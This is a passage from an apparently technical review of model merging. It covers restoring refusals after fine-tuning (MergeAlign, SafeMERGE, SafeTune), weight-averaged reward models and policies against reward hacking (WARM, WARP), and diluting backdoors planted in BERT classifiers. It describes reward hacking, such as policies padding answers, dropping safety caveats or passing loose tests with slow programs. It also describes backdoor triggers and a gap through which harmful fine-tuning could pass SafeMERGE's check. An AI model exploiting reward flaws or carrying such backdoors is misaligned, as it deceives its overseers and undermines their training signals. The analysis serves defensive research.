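| Specialist after ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8% | 74.1 | 49.6% |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 92.3% | 73.2 | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

MergeAlign made both specialists about as safe as the chat model with almost no loss in their average scores. Some individual scores fell more than the averages did. The finance merge scored 7 points lower than the specialist on questions about financial reports and 5 points lower on finding names in text, but 9 points higher on judging the tone of financial news.

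ORPO is a weak baseline here, as Thakkar and colleagues partly acknowledge. It was trained on 7,000 examples, whereas MergeAlign uses the results of all of Meta's safety training. With ORPO applied through an adapter, 81.5% of the medical model's answers on BeaverTails were safe. Updating every weight instead raised this to 89.6%, and keeping the adapter but using better data raised it to 86.1%, compared with 99.7% for MergeAlign.

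The MergeAlign paper suggests that SLERP did worse on safety because it changes all the parameters, which causes interference, but MergeAlign changes them all too. A simpler explanation is that SLERP discarded part of the alignment vector, because it divides each layer between the two models and the best SLERP version took the middle layers entirely from the specialist. MergeAlign keeps the whole vector. Lowering its coefficients below 1 reduced performance, which supports this explanation.

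The method failed on mathematics. Among Qwen-2.5 models, adding alignment to a code specialist made it safer and left its programming ability nearly intact, but the mathematics specialist became worse at mathematics and less safe. Dropping half of each task vector with DARE helped somewhat but didn't fix the problem. Thakkar and colleagues think that reasoning may be unusually sensitive to weight changes, but that doesn't explain why safety fell too. The two models may also have been poorly connected to begin with, which one could check by measuring the loss along the line between their weights.

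### Selecting weights with a mask

RESTA, averaging and MergeAlign apply the same rule to every weight. More selective methods try to change the fine-tuning update only where it harmed safety.

Subspace-oriented model fusion, which Yi, Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a mask to mark which entries of a task vector a merge should treat differently from the rest. According to Farn and colleagues, the method uses additional safety data to find the safety-related entries, then applies the mask when it realigns the fine-tuned model. Unlike plain averaging, it therefore needs safety data, and it depends on safety being at least partly separable from the new skill.

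### Repairing only the layers that fail a test

SafeMERGE is meant for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and it needs a second adapter trained on safe answers to harmful prompts. It tests each layer of the fine-tuned adapter and blends in the safe adapter only at the layers that fail.

The test starts from the same alignment difference that Safe LoRA uses for its projection, V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned), taken here between the chat model and its base. For a layer whose fine-tuning update is Δ, Djuhera and colleagues compute

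C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and ρ = cos(Δ, CΔ)

Multiplying by C turns the update towards the directions in which alignment changed the weights most. If the update already pointed that way, it hardly turns, and the similarity ρ is close to 1. If ρ is below a threshold, the layer counts as unsafe and SafeMERGE replaces its update with

Δ(merged) = α · Δ + (1 − α) · Δ(safe)

Take a layer with two weights where V = (4, 3), and a threshold of 0.7.

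- An update of (1, 2) turns to point along (4, 3). The cosine between the two is 0.89, so the layer stays as it is.
- An update of (1, −1) is almost perpendicular to V. Its ρ is 0.14, so the layer gets blended with the safe adapter. With α = 0.7, it keeps 70% of its own update and takes 30% of the safe one.

Raising SafeMERGE's threshold makes more layers fall below it, which improves safety but loses some of the skill gained in fine-tuning. The best values were between 0.6 and 0.8 across four Llama and Qwen models, and at those values SafeMERGE merged about 30 adapter layers in each model.

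The test can't catch updates that are opposed to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as catching both opposed and perpendicular ones. The numerator of ρ is ‖VᵀΔ‖², which is never negative, so ρ can't be negative either. An update that exactly cancels the alignment gets a perfect score of 1 and passes the test, just as it passes Safe LoRA's projection.

These are the results for three of the models after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The harm columns give the harmful response rate on DirectHarm, a set of plain harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data rather than merging models.

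| Model | Maths, Llama-2-7B | Harm, Llama-2-7B | Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | Harm, Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, Qwen-2-7B | Harm, Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 22.7% | 5.0% | 73.8% | 11.3% | 58.4% | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 27.4% | 27.8% | 78.2% | 28.3% | 70.1% | 25.3% |
| SafeInstruct | 26.0% | 7.5% | 77.4% | 12.5% | 72.7% | 13.7% |
| RESTA | 24.9% | 7.5% | 74.2% | 11.9% | 60.7% | 18.8% |
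| Averaging (Farn and colleagues) | 25.9% | 9.5% | 77.1% | 13.5% | 69.3% | 17.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 26.2% | 10.2% | 77.9% | 15.1% | 74.4% | 22.3% |
| SafeMERGE | 27.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 72.9% | 8.2% |

SafeMERGE has the best overall balance between safety and task performance. RESTA matched its safety on Llama 2 but lost more of the new skill, and the gap was larger on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Fine-tuning had raised Llama 2's PubMedQA score from 55.2% to 72.6%. RESTA lowered it to 57.1%, while SafeMERGE kept it at 72.2%. However, RESTA was safer on that task, with a harmful response rate of 5.8% compared with 8.1% for SafeMERGE.

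That is a much larger loss in performance than Bhardwaj and colleagues reported for RESTA. In their test, adding the safety vector to a mathematics adapter for the same Llama 2 model left its GSM8K score unchanged at 26.4%. Different vectors or coefficients could explain the difference, and a comparison run by the developers of a rival method may not show RESTA at its best.

SafeMERGE also has an advantage over the other merges in the table because its safe adapter adds new safety training. This is probably why the repaired Llama 3.1 and Qwen models answered fewer harmful requests than the original chat models. They may also refuse harmless requests more often, which the main results don't measure.

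The similarity test's contribution is less clear. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates lie inside the alignment directions to about the same extent, so the test may not identify the damaged layers. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with a rule based on Euclidean distance, which did much worse and cut Llama 3.1's mathematics score to 42.1%. But that is far below even the original model's 73.8%, so something besides a poor choice of layers seems to have gone wrong. Merging the same number of layers picked at random would be a better control.

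### Comparing repairs on the same damaged model

Each of these methods looks good in its developers' own tests. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a library that runs many repairs on the same damaged models and scores them with the same tests. They compared three of the merges on a version of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, tuning the strength of each repair separately.

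| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

Task arithmetic here adds a safety vector from a copy of the chat model that had extra preference training. SafeMERGE again did best, this time in an independent test. It recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals, while RESTA recovered almost none and made the AdvBench result worse.

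These results come from one small model, though, and the exam questions don't test what it was fine-tuned to do. Fine-tuning lowered the score from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a repair that just undid the fine-tuning would have looked good. Seth and colleagues also set SafeMERGE's threshold to 0.95, well above the range that Djuhera and colleagues recommend. At that threshold, most layers fail unless their updates match the alignment directions almost perfectly, so the repair was probably not very selective.

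They also compared task arithmetic with two slower repairs. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning with a safeguard built in, and NPO, an unlearning method, trains the damaged model away from harmful answers. The figures are average refusal rates over the seven sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
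| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The merge did as well as the slower methods when the damage was slight. After serious damage, the merge recovered much of the loss but stayed below the original model, while both slower methods ended above it. A higher refusal rate isn't always better, because a model that refuses 99.1% of harmful prompts when the original refused 78.1% has become much more cautious and may also refuse more harmless ones. The comparison doesn't report refusals of harmless prompts, but SafeTune has a test for them, so they would be easy to add.

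The library also includes Yi and colleagues' masking method, Safe LoRA and about fifteen other weight repairs. Seth and colleagues report that the three best weight repairs came within 0.3 percentage points of each other across eight models. They warn against ranking methods on such small differences because they ran each test only once.

The strength of a repair can matter more than the choice of method. The task arithmetic result for the medical model used a coefficient of 0.2. In a separate run, applying the safety vector at full strength broke the model, lowering its refusal rate to 13.5% and its exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

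A repair can also restore refusals in general but miss those that matter for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of answers that justified a decision by citing a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairing the weights raised general refusals to 93.5%, above the original level, but reduced the biased justifications only to 91.7%. The original model already gave such justifications often, so a repair had little good behaviour to restore.

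### Harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks and further training

All the unsafe models in these experiments had either been fine-tuned on harmless data or never had safety training. Bhardwaj and colleagues did train a model on harmful answers, but only to make the safety vector. Farn and colleagues say they don't know whether averaging works when the training data contains harmful content.

Safety may be harder to restore by merging when a model was deliberately trained to be harmful. Averaging shrinks a harmful update without reversing it, so it works only if what remains is too weak to matter. RESTA should work well if the harmful training resembles the training behind the safety vector, because the vector is then roughly the negative of the harmful update, and less well if it doesn't. SafeMERGE could miss the damage entirely, because harmful training that reverses alignment would pass its test.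 The closest evidence is more encouraging, since Hsu and colleagues repaired a maliciously trained model with a method that has the same flaw. Running SafeMERGE on such a model would show how much the flaw matters in practice.

Jailbreaks have also received little attention. Farn et al. and Djuhera et al. tested only direct requests, on the grounds that they were studying forgetting, not attacks. Thakkar et al. used provocative prompts from people trying to get harmful answers, which is a somewhat harder test. Seth et al. include 500 adversarial prompts among their seven sets, but a single average over all seven doesn't show how well the repaired models resisted the adversarial prompts.

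Seth and colleagues say it is an open question whether restored refusals survive further fine-tuning. I would be surprised if the restored refusals held up better than the original ones, which ordinary training had weakened.

Repeating the repair takes little compute, but repeated averaging with the original model shrinks earlier updates. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, averages it with the aligned original at λ = 0.6, then does both again for a second skill. The second average reduces the first update to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of its original size. Averaging with the already repaired model would avoid this, but would keep whatever damage remained after the first repair.

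### The need for a trusted aligned model

Every repair takes its refusals from somewhere, and the methods differ in what they require besides the damaged model.

| Repair | Other models needed | Safety data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Aligned starting model | None |
| RESTA | Aligned starting model and an unaligned copy of it | About 100 harmful questions and answers |
| MergeAlign | Base model and a chat model made from it | None |
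| SafeMERGE | Base model, aligned model and a safety-trained adapter | 100 to 2,500 safe answers |

Averaging and MergeAlign can make a model roughly as safe as the aligned model it is merged with, but not much safer. Thakkar and colleagues used only Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model when they tested MergeAlign on the medical and finance specialists. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives safe answers almost every time, and they don't know how well the method would work with a weaker chat model. Farn and colleagues warn that a merged model can also inherit biases or unsafe behaviour from the aligned model.

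The developer who fine-tuned a model usually has the aligned model it started from. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may have to rely on the uploader's claim about its starting point. If that claim is wrong, subtracting or averaging the weights mixes in differences unrelated to the fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues tested repairs only on models they had damaged themselves, and leave open whether their advice applies to models from strangers.

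## Averaging reward models and policies against reward hacking

Merging can also help earlier, during the training that teaches a chat model to refuse. Much of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a language model in their place, compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a numerical score. The chat model, called the policy at this stage, then answers many prompts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the scores of its answers.

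Developers usually make the reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a score. They train it to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ is the answer that the labeller chose and y⁻ is the other. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, σ is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

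### How a policy exploits a reward model

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing what it was meant to measure. Suppose hurried labellers tend to choose the longer of two answers. The reward model learns to favor length as well as quality, and the policy learns to pad its answers.

The reward score and the quality of the answers rise together at first, but later the score keeps rising while the quality falls. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy against a standard reward model and found that the policy's win rate against other answers peaked at around step 600 and then declined. In the paper's examples, the resulting model gave overly cautious replies where a helpful answer was appropriate. A flawed reward can therefore cause over-refusal as well as weaken refusals.

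Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, attribute reward hacking to two problems:

- **Distribution shift.** The reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers, but the policy changes throughout training and starts to write answers unlike any in that collection. The scores become less reliable there, and often more extreme, which draws the policy even further away.
- **Inconsistent labels.** People disagree about which answer is better, and tired labellers fall back on simple signs such as length, bullet points or politeness. The labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

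The usual protection against reward hacking is a KL divergence penalty on how far the policy's predictions move from those of the initial model. A strong penalty limits hacking but also limits what the policy can learn. WARM is meant to improve the reward model so that the policy can move further before hacking begins.

### Merging several reward models into one

WARM stands for "weight averaged reward models". It has three steps:

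1. Start from one language model that already does the task and add a layer that produces a score. Ramé and colleagues fit this layer first and use the same one in every reward model, which helps to keep the weights close enough to average.
2. Train M reward models on the same preference data. Each run sees the data in a different order and uses a slightly different learning rate and dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). The runs can also begin from different checkpoints of the starting model's own training.
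3. Average the weights of the M reward models, φ₁ to φ_M.

φ(WARM) = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The policy then trains against this single model. Scoring an answer takes the same compute as with one original model, but training the M reward models takes M times as much compute as training one.

The reward models have to be different enough to make different mistakes but similar enough to stay linearly connected. When Ramé and colleagues averaged two checkpoints from a single run rather than from separate runs, the gains were smaller, presumably because the checkpoints were too alike. With separate runs, the merged model's accuracy on unfamiliar summaries was at least as high as the mean accuracy of its two members. The improvement was modest, as all the accuracies in this comparison were between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

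### Why averaging weights differs from averaging scores

The older way to combine reward models is a prediction ensemble, which runs all of them on each answer and averages their scores. Memory and compute both grow with the number of models. If the weights are close together, the two methods should give nearly the same result, because over short distances the score is roughly a linear function of the weights:

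r((φ₁ + φ₂)/2) ≈ (r(φ₁) + r(φ₂))/2

When Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, marking the worse summary as the better one, the weight average memorised less of the training data than the prediction ensemble did. It reproduced fewer of the swapped labels and was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled pairs, but it was more accurate on new summaries.

They call the weight average "far better" on new summaries, which overstates the effect. For the pair of models in their main example, every accuracy on new summaries falls between about 70.8% and 71.6%.

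They explain the difference with a simplified network that has two parts. The first part detects features of a summary, and the second part sets how much each feature adds to the score. In each training run, the network learns a given feature with probability p. If it learns the feature, both parts contain it, and otherwise neither does.

With a large number of runs, averaging the scores gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights gives it a strength of p in each of the model's two parts, and the score depends on the product of the two, so the feature's final strength is p². The same multiplication shrinks a quarter-sized change in two successive layers to a sixteenth. In a network with L layers, the strength would be p to the power L.

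The next table applies this to six reward models.

| Runs that learned the feature | Strength when averaging scores | Strength when averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Most runs should learn that a good summary includes the main point of the post. A quirk that lets a network memorise one mislabelled pair will probably appear in only one or two runs, so averaging the runs' weights almost removes it.

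The argument makes strong assumptions, including that features don't overlap and that each run learns a feature either completely or not at all. More importantly, averaging filters features only by how many runs learned them, not by whether they are good signs of quality. If only one run learns to detect subtle factual errors, averaging the weights nearly erases that skill too.

### Testing WARM on summaries

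Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on a dataset of 123,000 Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, chose the better summary in each pair. The researchers trained ten much smaller PaLM models as reward models to predict these choices. They then ranked the reward models by accuracy on unfamiliar summaries and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten.

To detect hacking, they used two measures that the policies never trained against. One was a separately pretrained control reward model, larger than the others. The other was PaLM-L, which they asked to choose between summaries from two policies.

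They began with best-of-N, which doesn't train the policy. The policy generates N summaries of a post, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N gives more chances to find a summary that exploits an error in the reward model. They used up to 8 summaries per post from a PaLM model and up to 1,000 from T5, an older Google model.

According to the control reward, WARM chose better summaries than either of the two best single reward models or an ensemble of the two, both with the original labels and with 25% of them swapped. PaLM-L preferred the summaries WARM chose to randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of cases. No other method won more than half of its comparisons with the six-model version of WARM.

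Best-of-N puts fairly little pressure on a reward model. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of about

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the KL divergence reached several hundred, and hacking was obvious. The control reward rose at first and then collapsed. With WARM, it reached a higher peak and collapsed later, and averaging six reward models worked better than averaging two. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. The researchers suspect that the last four models, which were the least accurate, held it back.

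With PaLM-L as the judge, the policy trained with the six-model version of WARM beat its starting model 99.8% of the time and a policy trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time.

That is a large margin, but PaLM-L both judged this comparison and produced the training labels. The result shows that the WARM policy satisfied PaLM-L's preferences better, including any mistaken ones. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier evidence that PaLM-L's labels agree with people's about as well as people agree with one another, but they did not have people compare the policies.

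Their evidence that WARM beats prediction ensembles is also limited. To save compute, they tested only ensembles of two models. WARM did better even when it also averaged just two, so the result isn't simply due to having more members. But the experiments don't show how an ensemble of six would have done. WARM delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, so a developer would still need a way to know when to stop training.

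### Merging the policies instead

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, keep a single reward model and merge the policies that train against it. They start from the usual reward with its KL penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π(anchor)(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. The anchor is the model the policy has to stay close to, and β sets the penalty's strength. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence from the anchor. WARP merges weights at three points.

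The first merge produces the anchor. Normally the anchor is the starting model and never changes. In WARP it is a moving average of the policy's own weights, which the algorithm updates after every step:

θ(anchor) ← (1 − μ) · θ(anchor) + μ · θ(policy), with μ = 0.01

The starting weights still make up 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the anchor after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to its starting point early on and later only stops it from changing too quickly.

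The second merge combines two or more policies that trained separately on the same prompts in different orders. WARP uses SLERP, the method that follows an arc instead of a straight line. For two policies with task vectors δ₁ and δ₂, measured from their shared starting point θ(init), the merged weights are

θ(slerp) = θ(init) + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

where Ω is the angle between the task vectors and λ is the share of the second policy. WARP computes this separately for each layer.

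Choudhary and colleagues applied SLERP to the full weights, where it hardly differed from a plain average. Ramé and colleagues applied it to the task vectors, which they found were nearly at right angles. At 90 degrees and λ = ½, SLERP multiplies each task vector by 0.71, while a plain average multiplies it by 0.5. If both task vectors have length 1, the SLERP update has length 1 and the plain average has length 0.71.

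The third merge moves the result back towards the starting point:

θ(new) = (1 − η) · θ(init) + η · θ(slerp)

This is the operation Farn and colleagues used to restore refusals after fine-tuning. With η = 0.3, the model keeps 30% of its update. The merged model then becomes the starting point for another round of training and merging.

Keeping only 30% of the update reduces the KL divergence much more than the reward. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so 30% of the update causes only about 9% of the KL divergence. If the reward grew in proportion to the update, the model would still keep 30% of the gain. Ramé and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the KL divergence, showing that it falls to 30% or less under a linear approximation. In their experiments, the reward fell less than proportionally.

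### What WARP achieved on Gemma

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B and plotted reward against KL divergence from the original starting model. A method is better if it gets a higher reward at the same KL divergence.

With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and the researchers stopped the run. With the starting model as a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01 (the scale is arbitrary, and higher is better). With the moving anchor, the reward rose above both levels.

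Merging two policies with SLERP gave a higher reward than either alone, at a slightly higher KL divergence. A plain average had less effect on the reward but lowered the KL divergence. Moving the merged model back towards the initial model then gave better combinations of reward and KL divergence than any point in the original training runs. Merging more policies, up to five, improved the results further. Repeating the whole procedure also helped, although the gains shrank after a few rounds.

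The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of three models from Mistral, a French AI company. The table gives the results against two of them. Scores run from −1.5 to 1.5, and a positive score means that the model in that row gave better answers on average.

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
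| One policy with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The third-round model also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The largest gain was on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.8%. But the third-round model took six training runs, two per round, so some of its improvement over the single policy may come from the extra training and not from merging.

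These results are weaker evidence about reward hacking than WARM's. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no larger one to serve as a control. They acknowledge that their reward model tracks human preferences well only while the KL divergence is low, and that a policy can hack it when the divergence is higher. A higher reward at the same KL divergence could therefore mean better answers or more efficient hacking. The comparisons with Mistral's models suggest that the answers did improve, but none of the reported benchmarks tests refusals.

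The same uncertainty applies when a developer uses either method in a released model. Adoption shows that the method works in a large training run and doesn't spoil the results the developer checks. Testing whether it reduced reward hacking would also require a second model trained the same way but without merging, and developers rarely release one.

### Mixing policies trained on different rewards

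In WARP's main experiments, every policy trains against the same reward. Rewarded soups, a 2023 method whose lead author was also Ramé, trains each policy on a different reward and then averages the policies' weights in chosen proportions. A developer can adjust these proportions after training, as with the merges that Yang, Jin and colleagues compared.

Rewarded soups are meant to balance goals, not to stop reward hacking, but averaging a policy that exploits its reward with one that doesn't might also remove the exploit. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correctness vs Efficiency* on programming problems, using automatic tests as the reward instead of a learned reward model.

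The programs were supposed to be both correct and fast. The loosest reward ran them only on small inputs, so a slow brute-force program could pass. The strictest used every test, including large inputs. Zheng and colleagues trained policies from the same starting model with rewards of varying strictness, then merged the two at the extremes:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(loose) + α · θ(strict)

As α went from 0 to 1, fewer programs ran out of time or memory but more gave wrong answers. The share of hard problems the models solved hardly changed. Policies trained with rewards of intermediate strictness showed the same trade-off, so averaging the two extremes did not avoid it.

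Going past α = 1 subtracts the difference between the loose and strict policies from the strict one, much as people subtract a task vector to remove a behaviour. This reduced the exploit below the strict policy's level. At α = 2, the programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's on the 141 problems that both solved. However, the models gave more wrong answers on hard problems, and at extreme values of α they often ran out of space before producing a usable program.

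The researchers had a direction to subtract here because they had built the exploit into the loose reward themselves. Developers using a learned reward model often don't know in advance which of its errors a policy will exploit.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Averaging reward models removes errors only to the extent that the models make different ones. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of WARM that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the average probably will too. In the simplified network, a feature that all six runs learned keeps a strength of 1.00 after averaging, whether it is a sign of quality or a bias.

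All of WARM's reward models start from the same language model and learn from the same labels. If the labellers systematically preferred confident answers, that preference would appear throughout every model's training data. WARM is therefore better suited to random labelling errors than to systematic ones. The experiment with swapped labels tested only random errors.

WARP has the same weakness, and SLERP may make it worse. Suppose two policies learn the same small change that exploits a flaw in their shared reward model. If their task vectors are otherwise nearly at right angles, SLERP multiplies each vector by 0.71 and adds them, so the shared change ends up 1.41 times its original size. SLERP also amplifies any real improvement that both policies learned, which may partly explain why it raises the reward. Moving the merged weights back towards their starting point shrinks both the exploit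 and the improvement.

A prediction ensemble has two possible advantages over WARM against reward hacking. It can combine reward models built from different language models, which are more likely to make different errors. It can also lower an answer's score when its members disagree, which an averaged model can't do because it gives only one score.

But ensembles also "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that Ramé and colleagues cite. Ramé and colleagues also cite the study as finding that a simple average of the scores often does about as well as more complex ways of combining them, including those that use disagreement among the reward models.

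Sun and colleagues trained five reward models from the same Llama model and tested three kinds of ensemble on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for evaluating reward models. The table shows how often the better answer got the higher score. The Chat Hard category includes well-written answers to the wrong question.

| Method | All categories | Safety | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.8% |
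| Average of five scores | 84.8% | 78.6% | 50.2% |
| Lowest of five scores | 82.4% | 73.9% | 47.8% |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 84.0% | 76.0% | 49.6% |

Averaging the five reward models' scores helped a little overall and somewhat more on safety. On Chat Hard, all the methods performed at about chance, as we would expect if the five models made the same mistakes.

Disagreement was a poor warning sign in these tests. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, disagreement among the five models didn't follow the amount of noise. It was also about the same for ordinary chat as for unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, in which a single reward model estimates its own uncertainty, so another team should check these results. If the results hold, WARM loses little by giving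 up the disagreement signal, at least when all the members share a starting model.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much errors overlap between reward models that have less in common. It tested eight open reward models from several developers, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of one sound and one flawed answer. For questions on law, policy and compliance, lawyers helped to write the sound answer, and GPT-5-mini rewrote it to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The remaining pairs cover general questions and come from an existing benchmark.

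The sound answer got the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The next table gives the results overall and for two of the 13 kinds of flaw. In the first, the flawed answer appeals to fake or unsupported authority, and in the second, it leaves out caveats that the sound answer includes.

| Reward model | All pairs | Fake authority | Missing caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
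| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0% | 93.5% | 74.3% |
| GRM Llama 3.2, 3B | 74.1% | 43.5% | 21.4% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2, 3B | 82.8% | 85.5% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | 90.3% | 57.1% |
| FsfairX Llama 3, 8B | 71.8% | 83.9% | 40.0% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.1% | 85.5% | 62.9% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | 98.4% | 77.1% |

The reward models mostly don't share the fake-authority errors. Two did badly while the other six did well, so averaging the scores of all eight might correct many of these errors. Their weights can't be averaged because the models have different sizes and architectures.

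Failing to penalize missing caveats looks more like a weakness the reward models share. Each model scored the sound answer higher in at most 77.1% of the pairs, and the average was 60%. This flaw also matters for safety, because a policy trained against GRM Llama 3.2 could raise its score by dropping warnings and qualifications. That model scored the answer without them at least as high in nearly four out of five pairs.

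Liu and colleagues didn't test any averaged reward models, so their results support the shared-error objection only indirectly. The eight models also differ in their training data and base models, whereas WARM's members share both, so I expect errors to overlap more among WARM's members.

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to correct particular errors directly. Their method, HARVE, changes only the reward model's last layer, a vector w that turns the model's final activations into a score. They take pairs that the reward model scored the wrong way round and measure how the activations differ between the flawed answer and the sound one. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw. If P projects onto those directions, the new last layer is

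w(new) = w − α · P · w

With α = 1, moving the activations along those directions no longer affects the score. Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5, which overcorrect, so signs of these flaws lower the score.

On the kinds of flaw it targeted, HARVE raised accuracy (the share of pairs in which the sound answer gets the higher score) by more than 20 percentage points on average. For GRM Llama 3.2, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 82.9% on these flaws and stayed at around 84% on the other kinds. HARVE improved accuracy more than fine-tuning the reward model on the same examples mixed with general preference data did.

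WARM produces an ordinary reward model with a single last layer, so a developer could apply HARVE after averaging. Averaging would suppress errors specific to one run, and HARVE would then target the errors that all the runs share. But HARVE requires examples of each kind of error, so someone has to discover a shared error before HARVE can correct it.

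## When merging dilutes a backdoor and when it passes it on

Averaging reward models shrinks whatever only one of them has learned. Averaging should also weaken a backdoor planted in a single model, even if the person merging the models doesn't know it is there. How well this works depends on the other models in the merge, the merging coefficients and the type of trigger.

### Averaging models trained for the same task

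In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed weight averaging to clean backdoored models. It requires no training or clean data, unlike repairs that train a curved path between two models.

They fine-tuned BERT, a small Google language model, on four datasets, training one clean model and five backdoored ones on each. To plant a backdoor, they added a trigger to 20% of the training examples and gave those examples the label the attacker wants. The five triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, substituted synonyms, and words that tend to occur with the attacker's label.

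They then averaged the weights of all six models, giving each model a merging coefficient of 1/6. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five attacks.

| Dataset | Backdoored models | Average of six models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
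| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed within a point of the backdoored models' average on every dataset.

The merged model's attack success rate should be compared with the clean model's rate, not with zero. On SST-2 the attacker wants reviews labelled negative, so the attack success rate is the share of positive reviews that the model labels negative when they contain the trigger. A clean model has no backdoor but still makes some of these errors, partly because adding a trigger changes the text. In one example, the attack that adds label-related words changed "hits its mark" to "misses its mark". The clean model labelled 41.4% of the reviews altered by this attack as negative.

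Relative to this floor, averaging removed 94% of the backdoors' effect on SST-2, calculated as (95.0 − 23.1) / (95.0 − 18.4). It removed 99% on AG News, 87% on QNLI and 85% on OLID.

### Why one clean partner is not enough

The SST-2 results for each attack show how much the number of models matters.

| Models averaged | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Label-related words |
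|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 81.5% |
| Backdoored model and one clean model | 59.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 66.1% | 58.0% |
| All five backdoored models | 17.3% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 37.2% | 48.6% |
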